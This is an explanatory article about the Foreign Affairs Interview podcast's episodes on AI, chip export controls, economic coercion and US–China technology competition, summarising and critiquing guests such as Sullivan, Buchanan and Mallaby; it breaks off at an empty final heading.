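# Artificial intelligence and technology competition on The Foreign Affairs Interview podcast

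## The podcast, its format and its episodes on AI

*The Foreign Affairs Interview* is the podcast of *Foreign Affairs*, an American magazine about foreign policy and world politics. According to the magazine, it was founded in 1922 and is published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a nonprofit, nonpartisan membership organisation. One of the magazine's editors, usually Daniel Kurtz-Phelan, who runs the magazine, interviews an official, a former official, a scholar or a writer, mostly for between half an hour and an hour. Most episodes are about wars and summits. A smaller group deals with artificial intelligence (AI), computer chips, cyberattacks and the technological rivalry between the United States and China.

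Foreign Affairs released a one-minute trailer on 12 May 2022, promising a "biweekly" show. The first interview followed on 26 May, with the historian Stephen Kotkin on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The podcast's AI coverage began in 2023, which some accounts mistakenly give as the year the podcast itself started. The show kept to a fortnightly schedule through its first summer, later added a few bonus episodes, and was weekly by the spring of 2025. Apple's podcast listing for Foreign Affairs had reached 75 episodes by late 2024. Many of the conversations in 2022 ran under 40 minutes, while most of those from April to June 2026 ran close to an hour or longer. The magazine tends to repeat old interviews in August, so the episode count slightly overstates the number of conversations.

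Guests usually come on the podcast to discuss an essay they have published in *Foreign Affairs*, often within weeks of publication. Eight of the ten episodes in the table below follow this pattern. The exceptions are the episodes with the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose *Foreign Affairs* essay was two years old by then, and Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cyber defence agency, whose episode had no essay attached. The magazine releases episodes soon after they are recorded. Kurtz-Phelan spoke to Easterly on 30 July 2026, for example, and the episode came out on 6 August.

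Kurtz-Phelan conducts most of the interviews, including at least five of the ten on AI and technology, and his colleagues conduct the rest. Kate Brannen, then deputy editor and one of the show's producers, interviewed the former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy in 2023, and Kanishk Tharoor, a later deputy editor, interviewed Acemoglu. Justin Vogt, Hugh Eakin, Eve Fairbanks, Chloe Fox and Daniel Block have conducted interviews for episodes on Gaza, Russia, Sudan, the Chinese leadership and Iran. The show notes for three of the ten AI and technology episodes don't list an interviewer, which probably means that Kurtz-Phelan conducted those interviews.

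The host and his guests often know each other, and the magazine is fairly open about it. When Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, appeared in April 2026, Foreign Affairs disclosed that Kurtz-Phelan had worked for him at the State Department early in the Obama administration. When Michael Froman discussed trade in September 2025, the magazine noted that he is president of the council that publishes it. Sebastian Mallaby, who discussed AI policy in July 2026, is a fellow of the same council. Foreign Affairs says in an editor's note added to a 2022 episode that it requires contributors to disclose any affiliation that could create a real or apparent conflict of interest.

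Listeners are mostly told guests' job titles. The magazine identified Flournoy, for example, as co-founder and managing partner of the consulting company WestExec Advisors, but its notes do not list the firm's clients. A listener might want that list when a consultant argues that the armed forces must adopt AI quickly. The omission doesn't make her argument wrong, but listeners can't judge a guest's interests from the notes alone.

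### The episodes and the guests

The table includes episodes whose show notes present AI, chips, cyberattacks or technological rivalry as a real subject of the interview or of the essay behind it. It leaves out those whose notes mention these topics only in a list of world problems. The Acemoglu and Sullivan episodes only just qualify, because both ranged well beyond technology.

| Date | Guest | Present or former post | Subject | Interviewer | Length |
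|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Sept 2023 | Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman | Founder of Eurasia Group; co-founder of DeepMind and Inflection AI | AI and the power of states and companies | Not named | 47 min |
| 30 Nov 2023 | Michèle Flournoy | Former Pentagon policy chief; co-founder of WestExec Advisors | AI in the US military | Kate Brannen | 34 min |
| 28 Aug 2025 | Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman | Political scientists | Economic and technological coercion | Not named | 54 min |
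| 18 Sept 2025 | Anne Neuberger | Former top cybersecurity official, National Security Council | Chinese hacking of US networks | Not named | 54 min |
| 27 Nov 2025 | Ben Buchanan | Former White House official; scholar of technology | The American lead in AI | Daniel Kurtz-Phelan | – |
| 18 Dec 2025 | Daron Acemoglu | Economist and Nobel laureate | Technology and liberal democracy | Kanishk Tharoor | 58 min |
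| 23 Apr 2026 | Jake Sullivan | Former national security adviser | American power, with AI as one strand | Daniel Kurtz-Phelan | 58 min |
| 2 July 2026 | Sebastian Mallaby | CFR fellow; author of a book on DeepMind | AI competition and regulation | Daniel Kurtz-Phelan | 53 min |
| 16 July 2026 | Paul Scharre | Executive vice president, Center for a New American Security; former Pentagon official | Drones and AI in war | Daniel Kurtz-Phelan | 54 min |
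| 6 Aug 2026 | Jen Easterly | Former head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | AI-enabled cyberattack | Daniel Kurtz-Phelan | 56 min |

The table lists two episodes on AI from the autumn of 2023, then none for almost two years. Four followed between August and December 2025, and another four in 2026, three of them within five weeks of each other. The wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the American election probably account for much of the gap. Foreign Affairs does not mention AI in its notes for 21 episodes from 2024, even for interviews on China strategy with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, and Elizabeth Economy, a former adviser at the Commerce Department. Those 21 are not all of the year's episodes, so the table may be missing a relevant conversation from 2024. It also stops at 13 August 2026, so its totals are minimums.

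A looser rule would include a few more episodes. In February 2023, according to Foreign Affairs, the Stanford professor Amy Zegart discussed how new technologies were changing espionage and called for a new agency to handle openly available intelligence. That April, the development economist Lant Pritchett argued that rich countries short of workers should admit more migrants instead of paying to automate jobs, and the magazine cited ChatGPT in its introduction as an example of the automation he meant. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, appeared in May 2023, and Foreign Affairs listed the American technological edge on the battlefield among his concerns. Bremmer returned in June 2026, but mainly to discuss the Iran war and global disorder. Adding Zegart and Pritchett would move the start of the coverage from September to February 2023.

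Twelve people appear in the ten episodes. Grouped by the background that best explains their invitation, six are former US officials (Flournoy, Neuberger, Buchanan, Sullivan, Scharre and Easterly), three are scholars (Farrell, Newman and Acemoglu), two are company founders (Bremmer and Suleyman) and one, Mallaby, is a writer at a think tank. The groups overlap, since Buchanan is also a scholar and Scharre now helps to run a think tank. Suleyman is the only guest who has founded an AI company, as Bremmer's firm analyses political risk. None of the twelve is Chinese, and none is a safety researcher who works mainly on making AI systems reliable and controllable.

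Although the series is much concerned with what Beijing wants and can do, listeners hear about Chinese intentions from Americans who have watched China, negotiated with it or defended networks against it. Neuberger, Buchanan, Sullivan and Easterly all served in the Biden administration, so when they assess American AI and cyber policy they are partly assessing their own work. None of the twelve guests appeared as a veteran of either Trump administration. The podcast does invite such people, but for other subjects. Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, came on in November 2025 to discuss foreign policy in general, and Robert Lighthizer, the former trade representative, came on in July 2026 to discuss trade.

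### Chips and the October 2022 controls

Much of what the guests dispute depends on hardware. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers train by adjusting them repeatedly as the model processes enormous quantities of data. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition, and a graphics processing unit (GPU) can do many thousands of these operations in parallel. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes tens of thousands of such chips working together for weeks or months, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. Running the finished model takes more of the same hardware. The industry calls all this processing power compute. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. SK Hynix and Samsung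 in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands builds. American and Japanese firms dominate the supply of several other chipmaking tools. Each of these stages is a potential choke point, a part of the supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. China has its own chip designers, led by Huawei, and a large contract manufacturer, SMIC, but SMIC cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines.

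On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department used several of these choke points at once. It required a licence to sell China any chip that both moved data on and off at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a performance score of at least 4,800 (its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation). Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, reached both thresholds. The rules also covered chips made abroad with American technology, including those made in TSMC's factories. A second set of restrictions covered equipment and parts for Chinese plants making advanced processors (with features of roughly 14 to 16 nanometres or smaller) or advanced memory, and a third barred American citizens, residents and companies from helping such plants without a licence. Because the chip rule applied only when both thresholds were met, Nvidia designed the A800,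 which kept the A100's arithmetic speed but moved data on and off at only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia sold it legally in China until the department rewrote the thresholds in October 2023. Guests in 2026 were still arguing about whether the controls work.

The podcast gave the rules little attention when they appeared. Nineteen days later, Kurtz-Phelan's guest was Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. Foreign Affairs mentioned the rules in one sentence of its introduction, after Covid, Taiwan and Ukraine, and called them a "serious blow to the Chinese semiconductor industry".

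### Transcripts, show notes and essays

*Foreign Affairs* refers listeners to its website for transcripts. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) also re-released the Mallaby interview on 21 July 2026, with a transcript it labels as AI-generated. The text of CFR's *The AI Trilemma* is usable but rough, and prints the magazine's name in lower case. That slip is harmless, but a dropped "not" would be harder to spot, so any surprising sentence is worth checking against the audio. The texts accompanying the other nine episodes are the show notes and, in seven cases, a recent essay by the guest.

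The magazine writes the episode notes to attract listeners, and it praises guests generously in them. It introduces Sullivan, for example, by claiming that "no one understands that test better", referring to the management of an unstable world. The notes are reliable on who appeared and when, and usually on the guest's main claim, but they are little use for learning whether the interviewer pushed back. An essay gives the full argument, but editors have revised it and it sometimes has a second author. When Foreign Affairs introduced Buchanan, it quoted the warning that "the American way of developing AI is reaching its limits" from an essay he wrote with Tantum Collins, who is not listed as a guest. The quotation does not show what Buchanan conceded or added when Kurtz-Phelan questioned him.

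With Mallaby the questions survive. Kurtz-Phelan opened by asking what he called a possibly "simple-minded question about AI and geopolitics".

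## Company power, economic coercion and the American lead, 2023 to 2025

On 7 September 2023 the podcast released "How AI Could Upend Geopolitics", an interview with Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who was then running the AI company Inflection. Foreign Affairs introduced it by claiming that AI would change the balance of power between states and the companies that build the technology. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) write in *The AI Power Paradox*, the essay behind the interview, that outside China a handful of specialist companies decide what AI models can do, who can use them and on what terms. These companies guard their algorithms, so nobody else understands the models as well. Bremmer and Suleyman call this a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies hold the kind of power in their own domains that only states used to hold. They allow that the big firms may lose ground to many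 smaller ones as models become cheap to copy, but they expect the important decisions to happen outside government either way.

According to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*, the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. The ratio is about 33 to 1, but the comparison is rough because the government figure leaves out military research and the private figure probably includes a lot besides research.

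Bremmer and Suleyman thought policymakers were already behind because rules take years and new models take months. The European Union took a decade or more to introduce its main rules for internet platforms, and its AI Act, still a draft in 2023, was not due to apply in full until 2026. They wrote that the computation behind the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for ten years, or about five billion times in all. That is probably too high. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it was growing four- to fivefold a year, which compounds to a few million times over a decade. Regulators aren't used to growth on that scale either, so their argument still holds. They expected free, downloadable models to match the leading ones after two or three years, but by 2026 the lag was only a matter of months.

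They proposed three international bodies:

- A scientific panel would tell governments what AI can do and what the risks are, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- An arrangement between the United States and China would borrow inspection methods from arms control, apply them to chips and data centres, and try to slow the proliferation of dangerous systems.
- A "Geotechnology Stability Board" would respond to crises. It could take down an extremely dangerous open-weight model, or direct national authorities to do so.

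The takedown power looks hard to use. As they mention, Meta's Llama model leaked online within days of its release, and nobody can recall copies from other people's computers. Only the scientific panel now exists in roughly the form they wanted. The UN General Assembly set up a 40-member panel on AI in August 2025.

Bremmer and Suleyman also want AI companies to attend the summits and sign the agreements, because rules that leave out the people who control AI won't work. This could lead to regulatory capture, since the firms know far more than the officials they would negotiate with, stand to gain or lose billions from the wording, and could help write rules that keep out competitors. Suleyman also had a personal interest, since he ran one of the firms. Bremmer and Suleyman respond that governments would keep a final veto, that scientists, trade unions and civil society groups would also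 have seats, and that regulators would inspect the models directly. They add that the usual alternative has gone badly, because governments leave companies alone, the companies overstep, and governments then overreact.

The veto is the weak part of this answer because a government can only use it well if it understands what it is vetoing, and the two of them start from the premise that governments don't understand AI. Direct inspection would help more, provided the inspectors are good and don't expect to work for the companies afterward. The precedent they choose for the stability board, the Financial Stability Board, isn't much help either, because its members are central banks, finance ministries and regulators, not the banks that lobby it.

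### Choke points and coercion

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman appeared on 28 August 2025, ending the podcast's long gap in technology coverage. They gave a rather different picture of states and companies, in which companies build networks that states turn into weapons.

Farrell and Newman call this weaponized interdependence, a term from their 2019 article in *International Security*. In their account, businesses tend to join whichever network most others already use, because it is cheap and reaches the most people. Over time, most traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. Each hub has offices and staff in some country, so that country's government can give it orders. The government can then watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut people off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

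Governments have used SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, in both ways. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after the EU, under American pressure, ordered it to. The threat also works on third parties, since a European bank that needs dollars will drop an Iranian customer even if European law allows the business.

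In 2020 the United States barred foreign factories that use American tools from making chips for Huawei without a licence, and in October 2022 it applied much the same method to AI chips. China, the target of these controls, developed similar legal powers. Its Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, and in August 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

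China's strongest choke point was in rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, let a magnet keep its strength when hot, so makers of electric cars and missiles need them. The ores aren't especially rare, but China does about nine-tenths of both the refining and the magnet making.

In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Applicants had to describe the end user, which let Chinese officials monitor the trade as well as block it. Many manufacturers held only small stocks, and Ford shut a Chicago plant for a week in May. The United States then restricted sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China. After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve more licences, and the United States lifted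 the software restriction. In July the Trump administration also said it would let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The administration had blocked those sales in April on national security grounds. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the decision to allow them again was part of the deal over magnets.

In the short post *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (2025), Farrell discusses the essay he and Newman had just published. They conclude that the United States has to prepare for a world in which other countries hold choke points too, and that the Trump administration is "hopelessly ill-suited" to the job. Farrell grants that the administration had noticed the problem, since Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in June that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths.

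The first conclusion looks right, and events soon supported it further. In October 2025 China announced that it would extend its licensing requirements to foreign-made goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover chips made in Taiwan. China suspended the extension for a year after Trump met Xi Jinping.

The two choke points may not be equally strong. A magnet shortage hurts within weeks, but other countries can learn to refine rare earths, if slowly and at a higher price. Japan cut the Chinese share of its supply from about 90 per cent to about 60 after China restricted shipments in 2010. A chip shortage takes longer to hurt, but ASML's machines are much harder to replace. China therefore probably has more leverage in a short crisis, and the United States and its allies have more over a decade.

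Preparing for all this also carries risks. In August 2023 Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, head of the World Trade Organization, warned on the podcast that governments retreating from interdependence could break the global economy and leave the world, in Foreign Affairs' summary, "both less prosperous and less secure".

### Buchanan and Collins's grand bargain

If Farrell and Newman are right, the United States needs a more capable government. Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI, reached a similar view. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalled arguing since 2020 that Washington should worry less about data and more about computing power. By the time Kurtz-Phelan interviewed him for "The Limits of the American Way of AI", released on 27 November 2025, he thought American companies could no longer keep their lead without help.

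In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025) describe the "American way" as letting private companies develop AI with little public money or direction. The government paid for much of the early work on nuclear power, spaceflight and the internet, but AI had paying customers early enough for investors to fund it. They see this approach running into four limits.

They start with electricity, citing an estimate by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. (Buchanan advises Anthropic, as he discloses in the essay.) New power plants and data centres can wait years for environmental reviews and a connection to the grid. If companies can't get power at home, they may build in the Gulf states, which would give host governments a choke point they could use to switch off American AI during a quarrel.

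A Georgetown University study of research from 2010 to 2021 found that 70 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. Buchanan and Collins also argue that the Trump administration is driving such people away. They cite a forecast that international enrolment at American universities would fall by 30 to 40 per cent in 2025, but the forecast covered only new students. The Institute of International Education reported in November 2025 that new international enrolments had fallen by 17 per cent and total international enrolment by 1 per cent.

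Security is the third limit. A spy who steals a model's trained parameters, or weights, saves a rival the whole cost of training. Buchanan and Collins suspect that companies guard their secrets less well than the government guarded those of the atomic age. They mention Linwei Ding, a Google engineer charged in 2024 with passing chip designs to China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Better security would do little to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, because this requires only ordinary access to the product.

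The last limit is that the government has been slow to use AI. They point out that Britain and France invented the tank, but Germany mastered it first. The Biden administration hired hundreds of AI experts, but many have since left or lost their jobs.

The bargain they propose comes to roughly this:

| Matter | What the government gives | What companies give |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Faster permits and grid connections | The money for construction |
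| Foreign talent | Visas | Nothing specific |
| Security | Intelligence about hackers, help with vetting staff | Strict security standards when they do national security work |
| Military and intelligence use | Contracts, clear direction, limits on abuse | Hands-on technical help |
| Safety | Testing expertise, for example on nuclear weapons | Early access to new models |

Companies seem to get more out of the bargain than the government does. They badly want the power and the visas, while much of what they would give in return is voluntary. Buchanan and Collins concede that grand bargains "often work better as tag lines than as policy". They expect constant renegotiation as the technology changes and new firms arrive. They also think executives may not want to deal with slow and ill-informed officials, and that the government can't help an industry it doesn't understand.

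They don't address the problem that no one can make commitments for the whole industry. By their own account, the Trump administration began to dismantle the chip controls after heavy lobbying by industry. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, while the companies training American models benefited from their Chinese rivals' shortage of chips. Firms that can get what they want by lobbying also have little reason to offer anything in return.

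They suggest that AI could develop as American railroads did, with private builders and sensible public safety rules. That history is less comforting than they make it sound, because Congress didn't require air brakes and automatic couplers until 1893, more than sixty years after the first lines opened. By then, accidents were killing over 2,000 railway workers a year.

### The American lead a year later

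Buchanan and Collins expected the limits to become clearer over "the coming months and years", so a single year is an early test. The American lead in models has held as of December 2026. The strongest models on general release are American, and the best Chinese ones, most of them open-weight, are some months behind.

The United States has done better on energy than the essay might suggest. The US Energy Information Administration counted 53 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2025, and developers planned a record 86 gigawatts for 2026. Much of that is solar panels and batteries, which can't supply steady power by themselves. China is still far ahead, having added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar in 2025.

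China can't easily turn that electricity into AI, because it is short of advanced chips. It can make up for some of the shortage by using more power. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 of the company's own chips and outperforms a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, but uses about four times as much electricity, according to a 2025 estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis. This approach can work in a country with plenty of power, as long as Huawei can get enough chips made. In The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, described chips as China's limitation and energy and diffusion as its advantages. He also finds it hard to call the contest a race, because the two countries want different things from AI.

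The most important part of Buchanan and Collins's warning is about chips. They wrote that Beijing had prepared the rest of its AI industry to overtake the American one if it ever got them. Eleven days after the interview came out, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Guests in 2026 disagreed about whether such sales were wise. The energy gap is as wide as Buchanan and Collins said, but the United States still leads in models.

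Buchanan has since turned to the question of what winning would mean. Bremmer interviewed him about it in November 2026 for GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. According to its publisher, Buchanan and Collins's book *The Bitter Struggle* argues that how democracies win "may matter most of all".

### Acemoglu on work and democracy

Daron Acemoglu put democracy first in Foreign Affairs' *How Liberal Democracy Can Survive an Age of Spiraling Crises* (2025), his interview with Kanishk Tharoor. He was less concerned with which country is ahead than with who gains from the technology. According to a listener's notes on the episode, *A Conversation With Daron Acemoglu* (2026), he expected AI to add only about 1 per cent to American GDP over ten years and attributed much of the investment to hype and racing.

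The estimate resembles one in his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of work tasks and that firms could profitably automate about 23 per cent of those within a decade, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 14.4 per cent on average, productivity rises by about 0.66 per cent over the decade. GDP rises slightly more because firms also invest. He took his inputs from studies of models available by 2023. Today's models can do far more, so the figure is probably too low.

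His historical argument doesn't depend on that number. He told Tharoor that in the first 80 or so years of Britain's Industrial Revolution, machines made weaving far more productive while weavers' wages fell by two-thirds. He expects AI to produce big winners and losers too, unless democratic governments oversee it and institutions adjust. He prefers AI that makes workers more productive to AI that replaces them.

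Acemoglu partly agreed with Buchanan on China. By the listener's account, he thought top-down control stifles the competition of ideas there, and that the United States was damaging its own economy by cutting research grants and keeping out foreign talent. But he regarded the racing mentality as dangerous because he saw AI as a problem that countries can only manage together. He still held that view in August 2026, when Fortune's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (2026) quoted him on the "tendency to escalate everything".

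## The AI race, chip controls and regulation in the 2026 interviews

Acemoglu's complaint about the AI race came up again when Kurtz-Phelan interviewed Jake Sullivan in April 2026 and Sebastian Mallaby in June. Sullivan oversaw the chip controls as national security adviser and wants to keep them. Mallaby would loosen them a little if China helped keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. They agree on other points, including that the contest with China has no finish line.

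### Sullivan's case for the controls

Foreign Affairs called the Sullivan episode "Is America Losing the High Ground?", after his new essay. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) argues that China wants to control the things other economies can't do without, such as processed rare earths and batteries, and doesn't need to lead in every technology. He wants the United States to rebuild its industrial base and protect it with what he calls a "small yard, high fence". The government would tightly restrict a few sensitive technologies and leave ordinary trade alone. He puts advanced chips inside the fence because computing power speeds up progress in almost every other field. Relaxing the controls, he writes, would be "voluntarily surrendering one of the most decisive advantages" that America and its allies have.

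Critics usually say the controls backfired by pushing China to make its own chips. Sullivan replies that Chinese leaders had already made this a top priority. He is right about the dates, since China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls. But Chinese chipmakers lacked customers as well as money. Alibaba and Tencent could buy better chips from Nvidia and had little reason to try Huawei's until Washington restricted Nvidia's sales. The controls therefore probably helped China's chip industry, and the case for them depends on how much they slow Chinese AI in the meantime.

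The effect of the chip controls is hard to measure. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* describes Sullivan's aim as staying several generations ahead in chips and AI. In October 2026 he put the American lead in frontier models at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). That is a small lead after four years of controls, but nobody knows how large it would be without them. Chinese companies have got round the controls with smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. A shortage of chips also limits how many people a company can serve, even when its best model is nearly as good as the American ones.

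Other critics object to the breadth of the controls. Triolo, who leads technology policy work as a partner at a consulting firm, argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that controls meant for a few technologies now cover large parts of the chip and computing industries. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting lead, and would pair them with steady investment in American innovation. Sullivan also wants that investment, and asks for federal research funding to return to the high levels of the 1960s and for easier immigration for scientists and engineers.

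### Mallaby's trilemma and the "singularity delusion"

Mallaby's "AI trilemma" is that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, but these goals conflict. In economics, a trilemma usually means that a government can achieve at most two of three goals. Mallaby's version is looser, since he said only that the goals conflict "in certain respects" when he re-released the interview.

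He thinks the public's anxiety matters even if AI destroys few jobs. He calls a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could disrupt half of entry-level jobs within five years "pretty exaggerated", and mentions two economists who expected unemployment of about 4.5 per cent in three years. But by his figures, the United States lost only about two million jobs to Chinese imports over 12 years, and that was enough to turn its politics against trade. So he would act early, with investment accounts for young people that hold shares in AI companies, insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, and a shift in taxes from labour to capital. He sees "no downside" to being a bit more pro-worker, but higher taxes on capital would discourage some of the investment that his third goal requires.

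His worries about that investment mostly concern OpenAI, which he says planned to burn $660 billion in five years. He blames investors who give founders extra votes and don't ask for a seat on the board.

Mallaby rejects the view that if a model can write all the code for its successor, and the successor can do the same, the leading lab will pull away and nobody will ever catch up. He says people at Anthropic hold this view particularly strongly. In an essay with Sebastian Elbaum he called it the "singularity delusion", and when Kurtz-Phelan pointed out that he had been milder on air, he said he was being "tactful". He argues that a brilliant model on a lab's server achieves little until people use it. A company has to decide whether customers must agree to share their data and who is liable when something goes wrong. The country also needs enough data centres and electricity to run the model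 for everyone.

This is a good argument about how fast AI will change the economy, but it doesn't really address the singularity argument, which is about what happens inside the lab. AI already writes most of the leading labs' code, and a lab can use a model in its own research without waiting for customers to adopt it. Mallaby's fear of cyberattacks also weakens his argument, because he thinks criminals could do enormous damage with a powerful model as soon as they had it. Criminals have no compliance departments to slow them down, and a government in a hurry could ignore its own.

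He prefers what he takes to be the Chinese approach of using cheaper models across the economy. He draws his examples from a visit to four Chinese cities in March 2026. Cameras and a robot now service the Shanghai–Beijing bullet train, a job that mechanics used to do by crawling underneath it. Sensors measure river pollution well enough for a downstream city to pay an upstream one for cleaner water. An eight-day tour is limited evidence, and neither example seems to need a frontier model. They show that China is good at industrial automation but reveal little about how it will use more general AI. Sullivan has better evidence for the same conclusion about diffusion. He cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has shown that productivity depends on how widely an economy adopts inventions.

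Kurtz-Phelan also asked why people who had warned about AI from the start kept building it. Mallaby answered that DeepMind's founders once imagined a single lab developing the technology for all of humanity, with time to test everything two or three times, but they ended up in a race. He argued that no lab can make the world safer by stopping alone, because progress would continue even if Google closed its AI work tomorrow. Only governments can slow everyone down, he said, and it would probably take both Washington and Beijing. In the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, he then says that the labs "see no upside to making it safe". This is probably a machine transcription error, because he goes on to say that the matter is "beyond their pay grade", so he more likely meant that safety isn't up to them.

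### Chip controls or a deal on proliferation

Kurtz-Phelan put Sullivan's case to Mallaby directly. China will invest in its own chips whatever America does, he said, so the controls at least keep some of the best ones out of Chinese hands and leave China "a couple of years behind". (That figure is Kurtz-Phelan's and doesn't appear in Sullivan's essay.)

Mallaby began by rejecting Nvidia's argument for keeping Chinese customers dependent on its chips so that they don't build their own. The Washington Examiner's *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026) makes a case like Nvidia's about the wider world, arguing that American leadership depends on other countries building on American technology. Mallaby says he doesn't oppose chip controls as such, but he thinks they address the less urgent of two dangers.

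Mallaby thinks deterrence can prevent a war between superpowers armed with AI, as it did in the Cold War, so a somewhat stronger China might even be stabilising. The other danger is proliferation. In June he put China about eight months behind, and said that even a gap of 12 or 15 months would soon close. A Chinese lab would then have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which he believes could make the whole internet unstable. If the lab released it as an open-weight model, as Chinese labs usually do, every criminal organisation could have a copy. Counting from April 2026, when Mythos alarmed Washington, a gap of 8 to 15 months would close between December 2026 and July 2027.

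Open-weight models worry him because users can strip out the safeguards and the developer cannot turn the model off. When hackers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to steal data in Mexico, he says, the companies cut them off. He would therefore give up some chip restrictions in return for an agreement with China on proliferation.

Chris McGuire, a colleague of Mallaby's at the Council on Foreign Relations and a former National Security Council official, defends the controls by arguing that the gap in computing power is growing. In December 2025 he estimated that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, and only 2 per cent as much in 2027. Mallaby acknowledged on the podcast that colleagues he respects expect the American lead to widen, but said that a longer lead only postpones the problem.

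Postponing the danger would still help, because software companies could use an extra year to find and fix the weaknesses that a Mythos-level model would exploit. The controls also slow the same Chinese labs whose releases Mallaby fears, so selling them more chips would bring the danger closer unless the agreement held. The bargain would be hard to undo, since America couldn't get the chips back and nobody could recall a released model. A deal would therefore have to go in small steps, with each shipment depending on what China had done so far.

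Mallaby is less fair to Sullivan on diplomacy. He says Sullivan and other Biden officials see no point in talking to China because they believe it cheats and doesn't care about safety. But Sullivan calls for cooperation on AI risks, and points to the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. He thinks a technological lead gives Washington more leverage in such talks. Mallaby wants to use some of that leverage now, which is possible only if Washington still has controls to trade.

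The United States and China may have some basis for talks on AI. Kurtz-Phelan mentioned that Trump and Xi had a "reasonably promising" discussion of it when they met in May, although Mallaby had recently sat in a room with a senior Trump official and heard "zero thinking" about proliferation. In September the journalist Patrick McGee suggested that American and Chinese differences on AI may be "a little bit superficial" (McGee and Vinjamuri, *Trump and Xi Face a New Question*, 2026).

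### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Mallaby supports his claim about parity by observing that the only country to drop atomic bombs did so when it had a monopoly on them. But the United States was also fighting a world war at the time, and it didn't use the bomb again in the four years before the Soviet test of August 1949 ended its monopoly. The Cuban missile crisis, which Mallaby brings up for other reasons, happened after both countries had the bomb.

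Rough equality also isn't enough for deterrence, because each side has to believe that the other could still retaliate after a surprise attack. That is why both superpowers put missiles on submarines. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for AI. Satellites can count missile silos, but neither government can easily tell what the other's unreleased models can do, and a new model can change the balance in months. A close race might also tempt both sides to skip safety tests. Kurtz-Phelan didn't challenge the parity argument and moved on to how the countries might reach an agreement.

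Non-proliferation is a better comparison, up to a point. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered other countries civilian nuclear technology if they accepted inspections and gave up nuclear weapons. Mallaby imagines a similar bargain for AI. A country with a competent safety institute would get its own "kill switch", so a European company wouldn't have to fear a whimsical president cutting it off. Inspectors could also check the huge clusters of chips needed to train a frontier model.

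Finished models are harder to control than the materials for a nuclear bomb, because uranium and plutonium are hard to produce and hide, while anyone can copy a file. Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, so a regime that monitors only the largest data centres would miss more of the dangerous models each year.

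The history of nuclear controls also suggests that an agreement could be slow. Countries agreed the IAEA's statute in 1956, 12 years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China tested a bomb in between and didn't join the treaty until 1992. Mallaby notes that Nikita Khrushchev was difficult to deal with too, but he had been out of power for almost four years when the treaty was signed. Governments may not have that long to agree on AI. Mallaby expects an agreement eventually, but isn't sure whether something terrible has to happen first. He sketches a crisis in which DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, is about to release a Mythos-level model and the two governments have days to negotiate.

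### Compulsory testing before release

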